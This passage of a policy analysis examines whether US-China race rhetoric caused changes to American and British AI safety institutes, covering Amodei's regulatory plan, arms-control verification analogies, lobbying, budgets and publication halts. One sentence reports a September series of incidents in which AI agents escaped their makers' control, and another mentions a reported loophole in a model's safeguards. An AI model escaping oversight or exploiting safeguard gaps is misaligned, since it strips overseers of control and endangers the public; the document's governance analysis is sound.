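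Under this plan, an international slowdown would also require the United States to build a much stronger regulator first. Someone would have to test every frontier model, license private testers and defend a decision to stop a training run that might have cost billions of dollars. The US centre currently has neither the money nor the legal powers for this. In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026), a commentator who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, compares the embedded evaluators to the examiners who work on site at banks. He adds that Amodei wants a qualified agency to hold back models whose abilities pass a threshold without matching safeguards.

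Amodei wants officials to follow a defined administrative process when deciding to block a model, so that they can't make "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic had good reason to ask for this after the struggle at the White House over Mythos and Fable.

On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay proposing shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Parekh points out that they name no government role, waiting period or enforcement.

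### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that a regulator has come to serve the companies it regulates. He also argued that compliance would cost small model builders proportionately more than large laboratories (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). In September he had told the laboratories to slow down on their own if they wanted to, and said that product liability should discipline AI companies (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026).

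Anthropic's position makes the charge somewhat plausible. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and a rule that held every company in place would benefit the leader. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the November announcement, so investors apparently did not expect the plan to hurt the company much. But Karpf also objects to letting the industry police itself, and Sacks recommends something close to that.

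Amodei's answer to the advice to slow down alone is that large technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, because one company that breaks ranks can put the public at risk. Liability has a similar weakness, since a court can award damages only after the harm, and no company could pay for a pandemic.

The plan's details also count against the charge that it would entrench Anthropic. The company with the most capable model would usually reach a danger threshold first, so the government would be most likely to block that company's training runs. A spending threshold like those in the FRONTIER Act could also exempt most small companies. The actual effect depends on those thresholds and on who runs the agency, and Amodei's outline leaves both open.

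### Would China comply?

A second objection is that Chinese developers would keep working at full speed while Americans waited. Amodei raised it in an earlier essay, when he couldn't see how anyone would persuade authoritarian governments to stop. He still opposes a general pause, but he now argues that the United States can slow down if it also makes it harder for China to catch up, with strict controls on chips, blocks on Chinese use of foreign data centres, better protection for model weights and a crackdown on distillation.

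This answers the objection only if the controls work, and it brings back the security dilemma. The measures that would make Americans feel safe enough to wait are also the most likely to convince Beijing that the wait is a trick to keep China behind. Amodei also wants Washington to coordinate on safety with Beijing, whose industry he wants to hold back.

That combination may be workable. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc while Washington negotiated limits on missiles with Moscow. The Soviet government disliked the restrictions but still signed arms agreements because it wanted the limits. China might likewise agree to wait if its leaders themselves feared losing control of AI. It would be much less likely to agree if it couldn't check that the other side was complying.

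### Inspectors with security clearances

The shift towards security agencies could make an international agreement easier to verify, since a body with access to classified information might do this better than a standards agency. The United States and the Soviet Union relied mainly on spy satellites to detect cheating on their 1972 missile limits. An American agency with similar help could compare a Chinese company's reports with intelligence about its data centres, electricity and chips. American companies might also open their laboratories more readily to inspectors who could keep secrets.

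Better verification would make restraint less risky. In the example with two governments, a state that holds back while its rival races gets a payoff of 0. If the state could detect the cheating early enough to raise that payoff to 0.5, holding back would make sense if it saw at least a one-in-three chance that its rival would do the same, down from one in two.

But Beijing would also have to believe the results. It could hardly let NSA staff into a Chinese laboratory, and it can't learn much from classified American benchmarks. Former American officials told Chow that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may help win support for the talks in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say less in them.

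The Soviet Union long regarded inspections on its territory as a cover for spying, then accepted them in a 1987 treaty that banned a whole class of missiles. The United States gave its inspections to a new agency inside the Defense Department, so a security body can verify an international agreement. But the agency's inspectors worked under rules that both governments had negotiated, and missiles are far easier to count than AI training runs. No comparable agreement on AI exists, so the case for having security bodies verify one still depends on analogies like this.

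## Is the rhetoric the cause of these changes?

The US centre lost the word "safety" from its name, several of its tasks and much of its freedom to publish while American officials talked constantly about beating China. The rhetoric may have caused those changes, but the same officials also wanted to undo President Biden's policies, please AI companies and spend less money. From April 2026, they also had to deal with a model of unprecedented hacking ability.

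Suppose a minister cuts a testing office in half. If the minister would have left the office alone without the talk of a rival, race rhetoric is a cause of the cut. If the minister had already decided to save money and then told voters that the cut would help beat the rival, the rhetoric is only a justification. If the minister was always going to cut the office but spared the team that tests the rival's models, the rhetoric influenced the form of the cut. Officials rarely reveal which of these happened, so outsiders have to compare cases.

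### Five cases side by side

| Case | Name | Mandate | Money and staff | Place in government | Power to compel | Freedom to publish | Reason given at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre, 2025 | Lost "Safety" | Fewer kinds of risk; new work on foreign models | Narrowly escaped major cuts | Stayed in NIST | Never had any; its parent department lost the right to see test results | No known change | Ending "censorship and regulations" |
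| US centre, 2026 | Gained "Super Intelligence" | Same six tasks, but the NSA got the classified cyber tests | $10 million and part of a loan; two directors gone | In NIST, with informal reporting to the White House | Still none | Halt in June, then assessments of Chinese models | A new official term, for the name; none in public by August, for the halt |
| British institute, 2025–26 | "Security" replaced "Safety" | Lost bias, gained crime | £66 million a year, with more promised | Moved to the Cabinet Office | None | Publishes test results and warnings | National security and protection from crime |
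| Atomic Energy Commission, 1954–75 | Two new agencies replaced it | Both promoted and regulated reactors | Regulatory staff grew | Regulators sat inside the promoting agency until the split | Licences from 1954 | Withheld a safety letter and an accident study; advisers' reports public from 1957 | 1954: peaceful uses, private enterprise, the race with the Soviet Union. 1974: energy supply, public trust |
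| NASA after 1967 | No change | New panel to review hazards | More spending on safety checks | Safety officers reported to NASA's head; the panel also to Congress | The panel can't stop a launch | The panel can take its advice to Congress | Preventing another fatal fire |

Competition with a rival was a stated reason only in the Atomic Energy Commission's case, where it was a reason to build reactors faster. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new American centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick complained about censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". He mentioned foreign adversaries when listing the centre's tasks, but not when explaining the change.

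Officials can have reasons they don't state. Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion article that the American renaming was "no accident" and that it put innovation, speed and global competitiveness above long-term risk. He was right that the priorities changed, as the new mandate confirms. He also took the new name as a sign of the motive, but Britain's institute dropped "safety" from its name too, with very different results.

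### Britain dropped the word without the race

A government can take "safety" out of an institute's name without using race rhetoric, as Britain did. Peter Kyle named no rival when he renamed the British institute, and the centre-left government he belonged to went on to give it several times the US centre's budget and let it publish its results.

Kyle spoke three days after Vice President Vance's speech in Paris, but the plan was probably older than that speech, because three days is little time to agree on a new name, a criminal misuse team and a partnership with Anthropic. British ministers may still have been copying Washington, since Kyle's colleagues could have guessed what the new American administration would like to hear. If so, American rhetoric changed the British institute's name and perhaps its work on bias, but not its budget or its research on loss of control.

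A change of governing party explains the timing better than the rhetoric does. Seven months after taking office, Labour renamed an institute that the Conservatives had founded, and President Trump's administration renamed Biden's institute in less than five months. New governments often make such changes to bodies they inherit. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found that 62% of the American agencies created since 1946 had been terminated by 1997, and that political turnover made termination more likely.

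But a change of party should matter most in the first year or so, and it doesn't predict which way a safety body will change. Labour gave Britain's institute more money. In the United States, the largest changes to who tests models and who may publish the results came in Trump's second year, with no election in between. Biden's officials also wanted to stay ahead of China when they founded the American institute.

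### More oversight in the same race

American race rhetoric persisted in 2026. Trump's November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI for science, declared that "America is in a race for global technology dominance" (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*). By autumn 2026 the White House was promising on a website to win the race. Between those dates, however, Trump signed an order asking companies for early access to their models, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, and Republicans sponsored a bill that would let an official suspend a dangerous model.

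Rhetoric that stayed about the same can't explain why American oversight shrank in 2025 and grew in 2026. A sudden gain in AI capability explains the growth much better. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) attributes Executive Order 14409 partly to the release of Mythos, Anthropic's model with powerful hacking abilities. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order that Trump had revoked. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, complained that the administration had to "redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year", according to Eastern Mirror. Because the administration rebuilt some of Biden's work, a wish to erase that work can't have been its only motive.

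Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that legislation sometimes advances in "punctuated equilibria", long quiet periods broken by short bursts of activity. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones brought the idea from biology to politics in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They argued that a small circle of specialists can keep a policy stable for years, until public attention shifts and outsiders get involved. Bullock expects that if AI frightens or hurts enough people, Congress may suddenly want to strengthen the US centre.

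Shocks explain the timing of government action better than its content. An earlier draft of Trump's order gave the government 90 days with each model, which the final version cut to about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The Brennan Center reports that Trump rejected the draft because he worried it would stifle innovation, and that David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, dropped his opposition once the window was shorter. Terry Moe described this kind of bargain in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), arguing that opponents who can't prevent a new agency will bargain over its design, and so build in some of its weaknesses.

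The administration presented even this order as part of the competition. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says that the order will help the United States remain "the global leader in AI innovation". Race rhetoric may have helped shorten the window from 90 days to 30, but the episode is only weak evidence of this, because businesses in every industry complain that rules are "stifling innovation", whether or not they have a Chinese competitor.

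In September, a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their makers' control led to an even milder response. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the one-page accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it. By comparison, the Apollo fire led to a new law within seven months, though the deaths at Searcy produced no outside panel to oversee missiles.

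The American and British renamings of 2025 didn't follow an accident either, but they did follow a different kind of shock, DeepSeek's release of R1 that January. R1 gave American politicians something new to say about the race and gave both governments a practical reason to test foreign models. So even where the rhetoric and the changes appeared together, a rival's real progress may have caused both. But that progress doesn't explain why either government lost interest in bias.

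### Lobbying, money and a quarrel

If company lobbying drove the changes, they should match what the companies asked for. The US centre's 2025 mandate closely resembles the "front door" OpenAI asked for, and the September accord let companies police themselves. But OpenAI also wanted more money for the centre, and that money hadn't arrived by November 2026. Anthropic's lobbyists can't have asked the government to take Mythos off the market, and the administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Companies also want different things. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start", while Sacks welcomed it as companies "accepting responsibility".

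Lobbying and race rhetoric are hard to separate, because OpenAI cited the race when it lobbied for what it wanted. The export rules that Google opposed in March 2025 are a better test. Biden's officials had written them partly to keep advanced chips away from China, so someone who cared only about slowing China should have kept them. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind them. That fits the lobbying explanation, although officials defended the decision as a way to spread American technology and keep it ahead. The race can be used to argue for either keeping or rescinding the rules, so officials' appeal to it is weak evidence of why they made their choice.

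Tight budgets explain some of the US centre's weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls the centre's funding "precarious" and repeats reports that NIST's offices are "crumbling". The administration was also cutting bodies whose purpose it supported. The Brennan Center reports that the administration cut the staff of CISA, the cybersecurity agency, by a third, then gave CISA a leading part in the new testing scheme. A general wish for smaller government probably explains those cuts better than race rhetoric does, because an official who wanted to win a cyber race would hardly have chosen them.

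A tight budget can't explain why the centre stopped publishing, since putting a finished report online costs almost nothing. Similarly, the Atomic Energy Commission withheld a study of reactor accidents that it had already paid for. A tight budget also can't explain the British renaming, which came with more work and was followed by more money.

The administration's quarrel with Anthropic explains the treatment of particular people and products. In February 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its models in domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of power. Two months later the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as the centre's director. The order to withdraw Mythos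 and Fable followed in June. The administration's allies denied that the quarrel had anything to do with that order. Another apparent reason for it was a different company's reported warning to the government that foreign adversaries could exploit a loophole in the models' safeguards.

The quarrel can't explain the centre's narrower mandate, which was set eight months before the Pentagon made its designation. It also doesn't explain the delay to GPT-5.6, which belongs to Anthropic's main competitor.

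### How much of the secrecy is about security?

Governments have real reasons to keep some test results secret. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) connected the June halt to security concerns. If those concerns were the whole explanation, officials would withhold dangerous details about every country's models and release harmless information about all of them.

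That is not quite what they did. In July, CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which rates the Chinese model's cyber abilities as similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February. A defender of the halt could fairly answer that this report revealed little because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and test it, whereas a report on an unreleased American model might reveal more. That argument is weaker for a popular American product that millions of people already use, and it does not apply to the web page about testing agreements that the Commerce Department took down in May.

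The administration has also kept the rules of its AI testing scheme secret. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite a September agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Some of those documents may contain secrets about hacking, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

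The changes may also reflect a broader dislike of independent experts. In a letter to Lutnick, the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2026) objected that the Commerce Department had removed explicit bans on political interference from its scientific integrity policy that August. Besides NIST, the policy covers the census, inflation figures and hurricane forecasts, none of which is part of a race with China. The revision came two months after the halt at the centre, so it can't have caused the halt. But it suggests that the centre might have lost some independence even if nobody had mentioned a race.

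Coordination is a more ordinary motive. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos. A White House official mentioned coordination problems. Several agencies were testing the same models, so somebody needed to coordinate them, though this doesn't require stopping publication.

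### Using the race to ask for publication

The dispute over publication is the clearest evidence that race rhetoric doesn't commit a politician to less oversight. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross asking them to let the centre publish again. His office said in a press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), that this would "maintain America's competitive edge".

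Khanna (2026), a Democrat, made a similar argument in an August letter to Lutnick. He complained that the centre had no permanent director while Chinese models were perhaps three to six months behind American ones. He also pointed out that Trump's own AI Action Plan had told the centre to publish, "as appropriate", evaluations of how closely Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points. The centre had done this for DeepSeek in 2025, but had reportedly left the subject out of its latest evaluations.

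Race rhetoric does not easily explain this omission. A government trying to win customers from a rival would have strong reason to publish evidence that the rival's products spread propaganda. Diplomacy is one possible reason for the omission, since Washington and Beijing had agreed in May to start new talks on AI safety, but that is a guess. Alternatively, the centre's staff may have had too little time.

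Ronald Krebs and Patrick Jackson offer a way to study cases like this in *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms* (2007). They argue that scholars usually can't tell whether a speech persuaded anybody, because they can't observe what people think. But scholars can observe which arguments opponents feel able to make in reply. On this account, a speaker wins by leaving opponents with no answer that the audience would accept, even if the opponents remain unconvinced. Their main example is the Druze, an Arab minority in Israel, who pointed to their military service when they demanded equal rights. Jewish politicians who tied citizenship to service found this demand hard to refuse.

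Budd and Khanna both accepted that America must stay ahead of China and argued that a stronger centre would help. If they had instead said that Americans deserve to know which chatbots are dangerous, officials could have ignored the request more easily. But working within the race argument also limited what they asked for, since neither letter explained why the public should see a bad result for an American model.

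### What the talk shaped

Race rhetoric seems to have had its clearest effect on the form of the US centre's mandate. Before the centre was renamed, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party asked the Commerce Department to expand its role. They wanted it to assess the best Chinese models, compare them with American ones, help companies prevent theft and prepare for developments in the competition with China. Lutnick's mandate of June 2025 includes the comparison almost exactly as they requested it, along with a duty to assess "the state of international AI competition". Tight budgets or a change of party would give no reason to expect that task.

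The two committee leaders used the race as an argument for a larger institute. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the new centre on similar grounds and said that lawmakers now had to give it enough resources and authority, according to MacKenzie. If nobody had talked about China, an administration that disliked Biden's AI policy might have closed the institute. Rhetoric about a rival could therefore have saved the testing even as it narrowed the mandate, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

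In older disputes, such as those over slow nuclear licensing and the Federal Trade Commission's order against Rytr, the race looks more like a justification than a cause, because the people involved wanted the change before anyone connected it to AI competition.

An institution's design also affects how much rhetoric can change it. *Agencies by Presidential Design* (Howell and Lewis, 2002) examined 425 American agencies established between 1946 and 1995 and found that those created by executive action were significantly less insulated from the president than those created by legislation. The US AI Safety Institute was created by executive action, which suggests it would have been vulnerable to any president who disliked it, whatever reason the president gave.

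The events of mid-2025 fit this well. Senator Ted Cruz made an explicit race argument but couldn't get his moratorium through the Senate. Lutnick barely mentioned a rival, yet he changed the centre's mandate with a press release. A statute doesn't protect everything, since Trump removed a Nuclear Regulatory Commission member whose term was fixed by law. But the committee of reactor safety advisers that Congress put into law in 1957 still exists.

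### Where the Cold War comparison fails

The Atomic Energy Commission and NASA ran the programmes whose safety they judged. When NASA hid the Phillips review, or the commission withheld its advisers' letter about the Fermi reactor, officials were protecting projects their own careers depended on. Private companies build today's leading AI models, and the careers of the US centre's staff don't depend on GPT-6 passing a test. The old agencies' conflict of interest therefore applies more directly to testers employed by OpenAI. The American government still has a stake, because it buys these models and has promised to lead the world in them.

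Private ownership also changes where the pressure for speed comes from. NASA had one Moon programme, and most of the urgency disappeared once Americans had landed. If China stopped developing AI tomorrow, OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete for customers and investors. If politicians gave up race rhetoric, the companies might go nearly as fast, though they would lose one of their best arguments against regulation.

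The US centre and the British institute can't issue licences, which matters just as much. Historians can compare the Atomic Energy Commission's vote on the Fermi permit with the advice it had received, but the two institutes have no such votes to examine. Race pressure can't make them license something hastily. It has to influence what they study, who leads them and who hears the results, and it would leave fewer documents behind.

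A closer modern counterpart to the Fermi permit is the Commerce Department's decision to let Anthropic put Mythos and Fable back on the market. Officials there had the power to stop a product, companies lobbied them, and they decided after receiving technical advice. Historians waited decades for the commission's minutes. Nobody outside the government has seen a comparable record of what Lutnick, Bessent and Wiles said to one another in June 2026, including whether any of them mentioned China.
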